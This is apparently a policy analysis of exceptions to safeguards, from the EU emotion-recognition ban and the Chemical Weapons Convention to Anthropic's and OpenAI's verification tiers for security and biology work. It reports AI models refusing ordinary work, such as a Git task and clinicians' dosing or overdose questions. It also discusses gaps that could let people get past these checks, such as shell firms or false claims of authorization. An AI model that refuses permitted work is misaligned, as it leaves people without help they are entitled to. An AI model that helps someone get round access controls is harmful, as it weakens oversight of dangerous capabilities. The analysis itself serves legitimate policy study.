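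### Emotion recognition and AI therapy

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except those intended "for medical or safety reasons" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*). The ban has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

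Suppliers and employers do not have to apply for this exception. They decide for themselves whether their purpose is medical or safety-related, though a national regulator may later disagree. Without further guidance, an employer could call almost any monitoring of stress a health measure. European Commission guidelines rule out much of this. Under them, safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud, and general monitoring of stress at work does not count as medical. The guidelines do not bind courts, which have yet to test the wording.

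An employer may not need the exception. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* lists several systems that fall outside the ban, including those that infer emotions from written text without biometric data (measurements of the body or behaviour, such as a face or voice). A manager who wants to know which employees are unhappy could analyse their messages instead of their faces. The ban also doesn't cover systems that detect pain or fatigue, for instance in pilots, because these are physical states. A call centre may use voice to track its customers' emotions, but not those of its employees.

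Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the Act's general definition of emotion recognition includes inferring intentions, but the workplace ban mentions only emotions. Someone determined to avoid the ban would do better to redesign the product to infer intentions than to invent a medical purpose.

Illinois's law of August 2025 has a similar difficulty with labels. It allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, including therapy delivered by AI. A licensed therapist may use AI for administrative work and, with the client's written consent, for support that involves recording or transcribing sessions. But the AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, and the therapist must review any treatment plan it drafts. The state's professional regulator enforces the law with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

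This exception depends on both a licence and an activity. A regulator can check the licence in minutes, which is an advantage over a purpose test. The weak point is the ban's scope. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not purport to offer therapy, but it leaves open how to treat a general chatbot that discusses a user's depression every night without calling itself a therapist. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that one mental health app, Ash, had blocked users in Illinois, while another, Earkick, had begun calling its chatbot a tool for self-care instead of a counsellor. Ash's more cautious response left its Illinois users without the app, and Earkick's new description may not have made its product any safer.

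### "Purposes not prohibited" in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, contains the purpose test with the longest record of any discussed here. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a purpose the treaty does not prohibit. Those purposes include industry, agriculture, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The types and quantities must also be consistent with the purpose, so a laboratory that has made a tonne of nerve agent fails the test even if it claims to be doing medical research.

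The treaty allows fewer uses for the most dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1. A country may hold them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may hold no more than one tonne in total. A laboratory making less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to declare itself to international inspectors. Governments must approve facilities that make larger amounts, and the inspectors check them.

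The broad purpose test has worked well for new chemicals. Novichok nerve agents were not on any schedule when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but they were still chemical weapons under the treaty.

Fixed rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention caused trouble for legitimate users. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on the treaty's Schedule 1, and laboratories need tiny amounts of it to test for poisoning. The treaty required 30 days' notice before any transfer between countries, which was too long for a laboratory with an urgent case. In 1999, member states changed the rule to allow notice as late as the time of transfer for amounts of up to 5 milligrams for medical or diagnostic use.

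The exception for law enforcement has worked less well. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could present this as law enforcement, and the treaty was unclear about whether such drugs qualified. Member states did not decide until 2021 that using them as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement, and Russia voted against the decision.

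An AI provider can copy the treaty's small, specific exception for diagnosis more easily than its limits on quantity. A toxin can be limited by weight, but the length of advice is a poor measure of its danger, because one paragraph might be useless or might supply the missing step.

### The provisions compared

| Provision and status | Turns on | Who decides | What someone must show | How the wording has fared |
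|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright exemption for security research; renewal expected in 2027 | Purpose, setting, consent | Librarian of Congress grants it; courts apply it | Good faith, precautions against harm, use of results for safety | Improved over successive rounds; no defence under other laws |
| US Justice Department policy of 2022 | Purpose and conduct | Federal prosecutors | Evidence of good-faith research | Can prevent a trial, but the department can withdraw it |
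| EU ban on inferring emotions; applies since 2025 | Setting and purpose | Supplier or employer first, then regulators and courts | A medical or safety purpose | Guidelines narrowed it; text analysis falls outside the ban |
| UK testing scheme; power in force since June 2026 | Person and activity | A government minister | Authorisation and compliance with its conditions | Needs regulations and authorisations before it protects anyone |
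| UK defence for preventing crime with image generators; not yet in force | Purpose | Courts | The accused must prove the purpose | Untested |
| Illinois limits on AI therapy; enacted in 2025 | Licence, activity, consent | State regulator | A licence, human review, written consent for recording | Clear for therapists, unclear for general chatbots |
| Chemical Weapons Convention; in force since 1997 | Purpose, type and quantity | Governments, with international inspection | A permitted purpose and matching quantities | Covered new agents; law enforcement stayed disputed for years |

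### Fear of acting and false claims

Researchers complain that vague exceptions leave them afraid to act. As an invented example, suppose a study is worth $20,000 to a researcher and fighting a prosecution would cost $500,000 even if the researcher won. The study is not worth doing if the chance of a charge is above 4% (20,000 ÷ 500,000). A better defence at trial hardly changes this, because most of the cost comes before the verdict. A lower chance of being charged helps more, so the Justice Department's policy may be worth more to a researcher than its weak legal status suggests.

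Supporters of the AI exemption told the Copyright Office that colleagues had declined to do research because they feared losing accounts or facing legal action. These witnesses wanted the exemption, and their testimony does not show how much research these fears prevented. The British case is stronger evidence, because companies with lawyers and a clear interest in safer products still avoided testing their models directly. They were deterred mainly because the exception was narrow and they would have had to prove in court that it covered them, rather than because it was vague.

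The opposite worry is that anyone can claim a good purpose. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug-bounty program, as if they were researchers reporting a flaw. Both men pleaded guilty in 2019. law.co.il's *U.S. DoJ Revises Prosecutorial Guidelines for the CFAA* notes that the Justice Department's policy addresses people who merely assert that they are doing research. A hacker who demands payment to keep quiet is not using the findings primarily to promote security.

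A purpose test therefore works best alongside conditions that outsiders can observe, such as the quantity of a chemical or what happened to the stolen data. Where the purpose is vague, the drafter can put the burden of proof on the person claiming it. The 2026 Act does this in Scotland, where someone accused of possessing a manual on child sexual abuse must prove a "legitimate reason" for having it. Shifting the burden this way makes false claims harder but also makes honest people more afraid.

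A court can test a claimed purpose, but the harm may already have happened by then. That risk is often tolerable when a company can patch the security flaw being studied, and the larger risk is that researchers stay away. It is not tolerable with a pathogen, so the case for requiring permission beforehand is much stronger. If an AI system had a rule allowing "good-faith research", it would have to rely on users' claims that they are authorized, and users risk far less by lying to a model than by lying to a court.

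### Safe harbours for AI safety research

A safe harbour is a rule that protects anyone who meets stated conditions, so people can tell before they act whether they are protected. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for independent AI research. AI companies would promise not to sue researchers who worked in good faith and followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws. They would also stop closing these researchers' accounts, and independent reviewers could help decide who qualified.

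The first part resembles promises that software companies already make to people who report security flaws. The second is more unusual and probably more important, given the Register's finding that control of accounts was the main obstacle. It is also harder to grant, because a company that cannot suspend an account while somebody extracts dangerous material from its model has given up one of its main protections. The company would need to know quite a lot about that person before agreeing to this.

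Neither part needs legislation, but a company's promise covers only that company and cannot prevent prosecution. In 2024 the Register suggested that Congress might wish to act, and invited researchers to return in the next copyright round if they could show that section 1201 itself was stopping them. The first comments in that round are due on 7 December 2026.

In Britain, BILETA (2026), an association of technology law academics, proposed safe harbours for people red-teaming high-risk models. It was responding to a government consultation on the AI Growth Lab, a planned scheme for testing AI under modified rules. Britain's closest statutory equivalent is the testing power in section 111, which covers only sexual material. It does not protect researchers who check whether a model will help with a pathogen or a cyberattack.

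## Verifying security professionals

An AI company can make exceptions to its own safeguards without legislation, but it still has to decide what applicants must prove. Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide this for security professionals, whose ordinary work can include breaking into systems.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos model only to organizations in Project Glasswing, a group that secures critical software. Everyone else could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which loosened the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced that all three tiers of the enlarged program would include Mythos.

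### What approval can unlock

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* made a distinction similar to the one for Fable 5. Approval lifts the block on high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but an ordinary application cannot unlock prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. This limits the damage if a fraudulent applicant is approved.

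The current rules in Anthropic's guide prohibit some activities in every tier, including mass destruction of data, extortion, election interference and denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working). Some companies pay testers to flood their systems to see whether they keep working, but no tier allows this. The guide also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, a rule that will catch only attackers who reveal their intent.

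Anthropic's classifier rules for Fable 5 let anyone ask how a piece of malware works. But in October Anthropic warned that classifiers on its generally available models may interrupt malware analysis, and it told affected professionals to apply. An analyst with captured malware may therefore need a credential for work that the rules allow everyone to do. Even the fastest decision takes about two days, which is too slow for someone with intruders in the network, so a security team has to enrol before it has an incident.

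### The three tiers

Anthropic sets these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development, offensive tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
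| Approved users | No default limit; an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of the team's record | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of what Red Team Access still blocks |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on, managed devices with malware protection |

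From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key that won't work on a fake website. It will no longer allow long-lived API keys, which software uses like passwords to access the model. These controls matter because verification establishes only who opened an account, and anyone who steals that person's login can use the same model.

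Anthropic asks organizations to attest to these controls, so a careless firm can claim controls it doesn't apply. But software enforces some of them. In Anthropic's Console, where businesses manage their use of the model, Red Team Access doesn't work in a workspace until an administrator turns off API keys.

Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators need help with defense and can get it from the lowest tier. Anthropic is moving Glasswing members into Specialized Access without requiring new approval for current models.

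An organization can fail verification even if it has done nothing wrong. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel the applicant to hand over its access, and whether someone might divert the capabilities to another use. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Applicants can do little about most of these factors.

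### An application from start to finish

A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a Claude Enterprise or API account, and one of the account's administrators applies for the whole firm. Anthropic asks for the administrator's government photo ID, possibly with a live selfie, and the firm's legal name, address and business registration number. The firm also describes its work and attests to the security controls.

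The applicant then has to prove its record. An established firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), or a recent credit for a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws). A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. An in-house red team has to show that its company runs a serious security program, for example with a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand.

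Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access receives it while Anthropic considers the rest of its request. If Anthropic turns a firm down, the firm can reapply after seven days.

An administrator then assigns access to a particular workspace and adds the testers. Every administrator of the organization counts towards the limit of 75 users, so a large company with many administrators could easily exceed it by accident. If a firm exceeds the limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back under.

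The firm still can't use the model for its clients, because approval covers only work on the firm's own code and systems. To serve clients, it has to apply separately to offer a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work the staff have reviewed. The firm can't apply until Anthropic has approved its internal use, and the decision takes about another week. Penetration testing firms do nearly all their work for clients, so they should expect to wait at least three weeks, even if Anthropic meets its target times.

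Anthropic sets tighter limits on products built on the model. It accepts applications for defensive products whose customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. This is presumably because those products would let people Anthropic had never checked use the model through a verified firm's access.

### OpenAI's separately trained models

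OpenAI's February pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, used an automated identity check for individuals. OpenAI also invited researchers and teams to express interest in more permissive models. In April, it released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a permissive version of GPT-5.4, to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. OpenAI describes the model as having a lower "refusal boundary" for legitimate security work. It can also take apart compiled software to look for malware or vulnerabilities without the source code.

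OpenAI needed a separate model because loosening a classifier doesn't undo the refusals trained into the model. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compared how its access levels handled the same task, writing an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. By default, the request was flagged, or GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For users with trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user asked to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 declined even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool to do it.

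In August OpenAI reorganized the program, by then part of its Daybreak security products, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds the specialized models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports OpenAI's results on a set of sensitive requests, such as those about bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. Blue removes the outer safeguards that screen requests, so the small difference between the first two results suggests that the model's own training caused most of the refusals. But these were all advanced requests, and Blue probably makes more difference to everyday defensive work.

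An individual can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires a paid plan, an identity check, a minimum age of 18 and an approved physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. The program isn't available in every region, and support staff cannot override a failed check or explain it. Anthropic, by contrast, offered an appeal form in July and said it expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. After a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individuals and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing approval.

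OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a longer process for companies. The company fills in a form, and Persona, an identity verification firm, checks that the business is genuine. OpenAI then decides whether the company is eligible for Blue, Red or both. The reduced refusals stay off until an administrator enables them for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, people who sign in with ChatGPT must also switch Daybreak on before making a request. This is sensible because it prevents employees who don't need the exception from using it by accident, but an approved analyst who forgets to switch it on gets the same refusals as anyone else.

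OpenAI doesn't let customers use Daybreak access for client-facing services. It directs companies that want to do this to a separate partner program. Its newest specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval on top of Red.

### What each proof shows

A verification scheme combines several kinds of evidence, and each establishes less than it may seem to:

| Proof | What it establishes | What it leaves unproved |
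|---|---|---|
| Government ID with a live selfie | The applicant is probably the person on the document | Intent, skill, employer |
| Business registration | A legal entity exists | Whether it does real security work |
| Email address at a company's domain | The applicant controls an account there | Their role, and whether their employer knows about the application |
| Physical security key | Whoever signs in has the key | Who that person is and what they want |
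| Offensive security certification | Skill, at the time of the exam | What the holder does with the skill |
| CVE credit | The person or firm helped find at least one real flaw | Their conduct the rest of the time |
| Client reference or old test report | A past client probably agreed to a test | Whether the next target has agreed |
| Promise to get each test authorized | The organization accepts a rule | Whether it follows the rule |

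Identity checks predict behavior poorly, since most criminals have a passport. They are useful mainly because they let the provider ban a person instead of an email address, and give the police a name if something goes wrong.

Proof of a track record separates attackers from defenders better than an ID check does, but it also excludes more defenders. In a hypothetical example, 98% of legitimate applicants and 70% of malicious ones can pass an ID check. The ratio of the two pass rates is 1.4, so the check barely raises the break-even for answering dangerous requests. If 20% of legitimate applicants and 0.5% of malicious ones have a CVE credit, the ratio is 40, but requiring one would turn away 80% of legitimate applicants. Anthropic lets in more honest firms by accepting any one of several proofs from an established firm, but this also lets a dishonest firm choose whichever proof is easiest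 to fake or buy.

The largest gap in verification is permission to test a particular target. A certified tester from a registered company who attacks a stranger's server is still breaking the law. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid this, but their published rules don't require users to prove the owner's consent before each test. Anthropic's Specialized Access comes closest, requiring applicants to show that they are authorized to test the relevant type of system. In OpenAI's May example, the user named a live website, and the published prompt contained no evidence that its owner had agreed. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that widening access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorized.

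OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which should stop an honest tester's AI agent from accidentally entering someone else's network. But a dishonest researcher can include a stranger's systems in the scope.

A provider could sometimes check directly that a user controls a server before the model attacks it. Anthropic already makes customers who use Claude through a cloud company run a command in their cloud account to prove that they administer it, and the same technique could work for servers. It would suit in-house teams well. Outside testers would need the server's owner to run the command, which many clients might accept as part of the contract. The technique wouldn't suit bug bounties, because a company that invites thousands of strangers to test its website won't run a command for each of them.

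### An independent bug bounty hunter

Suppose a freelancer makes her living from bug bounties, which are rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws. She thinks she has found a serious flaw in a company's website and wants an AI model to write an exploit that proves it. The company's bounty rules allow this.

At Anthropic, she applies as an individual from a paid account. She provides her passport and perhaps a selfie, describes her work, and should have an answer in about two days. She doesn't need the extra approval that client work requires, because Anthropic counts independent bounty research as internal use, even though the systems she tests belong to someone else.

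She gets Defense Access, which covers "vulnerability triage and validation", so Claude should help her work out whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Exploit development requires Red Team Access, which is only for organizations. The two overlap, because exploiting a flaw is often the most convincing way to confirm it. She may get a harmless test that triggers the bug, but she can't count on getting a working exploit that takes over the server, which some bounty programs pay much more for.

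She could try to qualify by starting a company. The route for small firms requires two certified testers, which rules out a one-person business. The route for established firms requires only one proof, such as a recent CVE credit in the firm's own name, and the guide sets no minimum age or size for the firm. If she registered a company and published her next finding under its name, she might meet the written criteria. She would also have to attest to a background check, presumably on herself. Anthropic warns that meeting the criteria doesn't guarantee approval, and a reviewer could reasonably recognize the company as a workaround. Still, she might become eligible without any change in her skills.

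OpenAI would stop her at a slightly different point. As an individual she can get Blue access, and in May the equivalent access was enough to get an exploit for a published flaw on a local test server. Her flaw is unpublished and on a live website, so she would probably need a Red model. OpenAI says that some individuals may have Red access as an exception, but that individuals cannot apply for it.

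There is a reasonable case for restricting individuals. An organization can check its staff, control their devices and notice when someone behaves strangely, while a freelancer has no colleagues to do this. An organization also has more to lose. But belonging to an organization is only a rough proxy for these protections, and bounty hunters have a public record of reporting flaws instead of exploiting them, which many companies lack. A bounty platform could vouch for a hunter's record and confirm which systems a program covers, giving the provider better evidence about both the person and the target than a business registration does.

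### Selected partners or broad access

A provider can choose its users itself instead of writing rules for applicants, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. About 40 organizations had access to Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios. In June Anthropic added 150 more, in 15 countries and in industries including power and healthcare, for a total of about 200 (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026)).

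Anthropic's main argument for limiting access to selected partners, made when it expanded Glasswing, was that a wider release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A short list also gives attackers fewer accounts to steal. And if the partners maintain software that millions of people run, giving access to a few hundred organizations can protect many others. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by June.

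In April, OpenAI argued for broad access, writing that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and that clear criteria and automated checks should decide instead. A small hospital is unlikely to be on anyone's list of critical partners, but criminals attack small hospitals too. Choosing users by hand also makes some people suspicious. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, complained that Mythos was "(allegedly)" too powerful to release and went only to those Anthropic had hand-selected. He wrote this after Claude refused to help him look for patterns in the settings of Git, a common programming tool.

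The benefit of limiting access to selected partners depends on how long their head start lasts and what they do with it. If attackers will have an equally good model in six months, partners make everyone safer only if they fix their worst flaws by then, rather than just find them. The evidence for Glasswing is mixed. In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." Broad access would not necessarily reduce risk more, because thousands of newly verified users could add to the backlog of unfixed flaws. It would help most where the new users are responsible for the vulnerable systems and can fix them.

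The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. Anthropic now accepts applications from individuals, but still reviews access to its top tier case by case with the US government. OpenAI has become more selective with its strongest models. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability on the company's own scale (OpenAI (2026)). Individuals with Blue access get Astra only with its standard safeguards.

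Anthropic and OpenAI place different limits on verified individuals. Anthropic lets them use Mythos, its strongest model, but only for defensive work. OpenAI reduces refusals for them, but only on models less capable than its best. Anthropic's approach is better for a defender with a hard problem, such as unfamiliar malware. But an impostor who passes the individual check also gets looser safeguards on Anthropic's best model, so Anthropic relies more on classifiers to separate defensive requests from offensive ones.

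## Verifying biologists and clinicians

An attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of the company's models, gives this as one reason to worry especially about biology. By contrast, if an impostor passes a security company's checks and breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can usually patch the flaw and restore its data.

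The team's other reason is that materials are easier to get. Attackers used to need scarce supplies as well as knowledge, and the scarcity protected the public by accident. Made-to-order DNA is now cheaper and suppliers sell standard kits for laboratory work, so a lack of knowledge now holds back a larger share of would-be attackers.

Even so, the need for physical materials gives biology some protection that cybersecurity lacks. Someone with the design for a pathogen still has to make it, whereas an exploit only has to be run. In the US, a laboratory must register with the government before it can hold agents on a federal list that includes anthrax and Ebola, and the FBI screens the people who will have access. An AI company's check is therefore one of several barriers, though the others are weaker against a new pathogen that is not on any list.

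Legitimate biologists also need the dangerous material more often than security professionals do. Anthropic can ban help with ransomware for everyone because few defenders need to write it. But as Anthropic points out, scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Advice on growing it is the same whoever asks, and even a very precise classifier can't tell a vaccine maker from an attacker, so the provider has to find out about the user's project.

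### How strong the check has to be

In biology, a qualification is weaker evidence of an applicant's good intentions, because a weapons program would also want good scientists. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Such a state can provide an applicant with a real degree and a real laboratory.

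Checking qualifications can still reduce the risk, depending on what the model can do. Anthropic judged in September, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. If that is right, admitting only experienced biologists keeps out many of the people who would gain most from the model. If a model could replace those rare experts, a malicious biologist would gain far more from it, and checking qualifications would do little to stop them.

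The break-even rule roughly indicates how strong a check must be. In the earlier worked example, a check with a pass-rate ratio of 18 justified answering approved users if the harm H was below about 3,790 times the benefit B. If H is 100,000 times B, the ratio must be at least about 475.

No single document is likely to achieve that. Two independent checks of the same quality would give a ratio of 324 (18 × 18). Three would give 5,832, but only 73% of legitimate applicants would pass all of them. Real checks also overlap, because a malicious scientist at a good university will pass checks on identity, employment and the university. So the provider needs evidence from someone who knows what the scientist is working on.

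### Biosafety committees

Many institutions already have a committee that reviews biologists' planned experiments, precautions and training. In the US, an institution that receives money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material must have a biosafety committee of at least five members, including two from outside the institution. Penetration testers have no comparable committee and get permission from one client at a time.

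A biosafety committee could tell an AI company that a project exists, who works on it, which organism they use and what precautions they take. The applicant would usually already have the committee's approval letter. The company should contact the committee through the institution's public address, because an applicant who forges a letter can also supply a false contact.

But the committee's approval covers the laboratory work and is little help in predicting what the researchers will ask an AI model. A scientist with permission to grow a weakened flu virus could ask how to make it spread more easily. A project done entirely on a computer, such as designing a protein, may never go before a committee. Companies that take no NIH money may not have one, and other countries have different systems. Committees also mainly look for accidents, and their members are often colleagues of the people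 they review, so approval is good evidence that a project is real but poor evidence that a scientist isn't secretly planning harm.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers' restrictions on model output before it had a named program for doing so. It made these exceptions under its earlier ASL-3 standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models.

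By late August Anthropic was working with the US government on the biology access it had planned at Fable 5's launch, and had enrolled the first participants. On 1 September its system card for version 5.1 named the Life Sciences Verification Program as vetted users' route to Mythos 5.1 with looser life-science safeguards. A few days later, IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) described the program as invite-only, and Anthropic said enrollment for scientists would open soon. Life sciences researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2, the November model.

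Press accounts describe two kinds of grant. A standard grant covers a team and must be renewed every year, while a high-risk grant covers one project and must be renewed every six months. Users must keep to the purpose they declared. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 doesn't describe the grants, so applicants should confirm these terms before planning research around them.

The program covers Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, which matters because the cheaper models have become good at biology too. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, and that Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A protein designer whose application covered only Opus would lose little on that kind of task.

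Scientists in other fields need an exception much less. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, the public Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. These averages don't show how much the safeguards affect the few researchers whose whole project falls in the blocked area.

Users of Mythos also give up some confidentiality. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which a drug company may dislike if it is asking about a molecule it has not yet patented. Anthropic is developing a way to run the monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is available, eligible customers in its cybersecurity program who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2, but the page lists no such exception for life scientists.

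Anthropic also verifies scientists for a subscription offer unrelated to safeguards. In August it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. The head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution could apply and then add the laboratory's researchers. Biologists and chemists who got one were still limited to Opus-class models for their research. A light check is fine for a discount, since wrongly approving someone costs Anthropic a subscription. Reusing that check for pathogen research just because the applicant's name is already on file would be a mistake.

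### OpenAI's biology program

OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program, which appears to be the earlier of its two schemes, was open only to existing institutional customers, who applied through their account representative. OpenAI reviewed their biosafety and security controls and what they planned to do. Approved institutions got more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocked anything associated with weapons.

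OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a public form that organizations can fill in without an existing OpenAI account. This removes an arbitrary obstacle, since having a sales contact is not evidence of good biosafety. Approved organizations get access to OpenAI's mainline models. Those that want its most capable biology models must apply separately for GPT-Rosalind.

Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on their organization's behalf. The organization must have a biology research purpose that fits its mission. A vaccine institute meets this requirement easily, but it rules out a marketing firm that suddenly wants to study viruses. Independent biologists can't meet the requirements even if they have good reasons for applying, because they have no institution to name.

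OpenAI's broad list of possible uses includes developing drugs, vaccines and diagnostics, clinical and public health work, biosafety, supervised teaching, and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means investors examining a biotech company. But each customer may use the program only for the activities in its own approved application. If a laboratory approved for vaccine research starts a project on toxins, it has to tell OpenAI. Failing to report such a change is a material breach of contract, even if the new project is harmless.

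The organization also promises to have policies on misconduct and a way for staff to report it. It must control the risk from insiders, for example by regularly reviewing who has access and dividing up the duties of people with special privileges. It must name someone to watch for insider threats and oversee use of the program, and it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or a stolen login. These requirements are sensible for biology, where a legitimate employee who turns malicious is harder to screen out than a fake company, but they are a lot to ask of a four-person start-up.

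If someone misuses the access in breach of the terms, the organization must cover OpenAI's costs from third-party claims. Government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. The clause gives a university's lawyers a reason to care who has a login, but it would provide little compensation for the worst outcomes, such as an epidemic, because the damage would far exceed what any university could pay.

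OpenAI can suspend access at its own discretion without a refund, and can change the terms by posting a new version online. A laboratory halfway through a two-year project therefore has little assurance of keeping access.

| | Anthropic standard grant, per press accounts | Anthropic high-risk grant, per press accounts | OpenAI biology research access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what it covers | A team | One project | An organization |
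| Permitted use | The declared purpose | The declared purpose | Activities in the approved application |
| Renewal | Yearly | Every six months | No interval in the published terms; OpenAI can ask for more evidence at any time |

### Access for a person or for a project

In Anthropic's cybersecurity program, by contrast, security teams apply for the tier that suits their kind of work and use it for whatever jobs come up. A penetration tester may have a new client every week, so approving each job separately would make the program nearly useless. A biology project is much easier to approve individually because it often lasts for years and already has a written plan.

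Granting access for a specific project, rather than to a whole laboratory, gives fewer people looser safeguards, and for less time. Suppose a laboratory has 20 members, and only four work on a dangerous virus. A yearly grant for everyone creates 240 person-months of access (20 × 12). A six-month grant for the four creates 24 (4 × 6). If the risk of a stolen login or a malicious insider rises in proportion to person-months, the project grant carries a tenth of the risk.

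A declared project also lets the provider check whether requests fit the approved work. Questions about anthrax from a team approved to work on malaria vaccines would stand out, but they would look normal if the provider had approved the same people simply as "biologists".

The main drawback of a narrow grant is that research changes direction. A team studying how a virus enters cells may find that a toxin uses the same route and want to follow it up immediately, but they have to ask for permission or stop. Some researchers will be tempted to describe their projects vaguely at the start so that they can change direction later, which defeats the purpose of declaring a project. A provider can reduce the temptation by reviewing small amendments quickly.

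Reviewing projects also takes more staff than reviewing teams. Suppose 1,000 teams have three projects each and every review takes four hours. Reviewing each team once a year would take 4,000 hours, or a little over two full-time reviewers. Reviewing each project twice a year would take 24,000 hours, or about 13 reviewers. If only a tenth of the projects are dangerous enough to need their own review, the provider could review all the teams yearly and those 300 projects twice a year in 6,400 hours, with fewer than four reviewers.

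The two kinds of grant that press accounts attribute to Anthropic fit this reasoning. The hard part is deciding which projects count as high-risk, because every team has an incentive to classify its own work as standard.

### Questions clinicians have to ask

Doctors and nurses can trigger safeguards with questions that have nothing to do with pathogens. A doctor treating an overdose has to know what dose is dangerous, how that depends on body weight and the time since the patient took the drug, and when an antidote stops working. A palliative care nurse switching a patient from one opioid to another needs to know the equivalent dose, and a mistake can stop the patient's breathing.

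A clinician assessing a suicidal patient asks whether the patient has a method in mind and has the means at home, so that someone can remove the means. A clinician who uses an AI model to prepare for that conversation has to discuss methods with it. A sexual health nurse may have to ask a teenager about specific sexual acts to decide which tests to offer. Drugs that prevent HIV after exposure have to be started within 72 hours, so a refusal that sends the nurse elsewhere for information can delay treatment.

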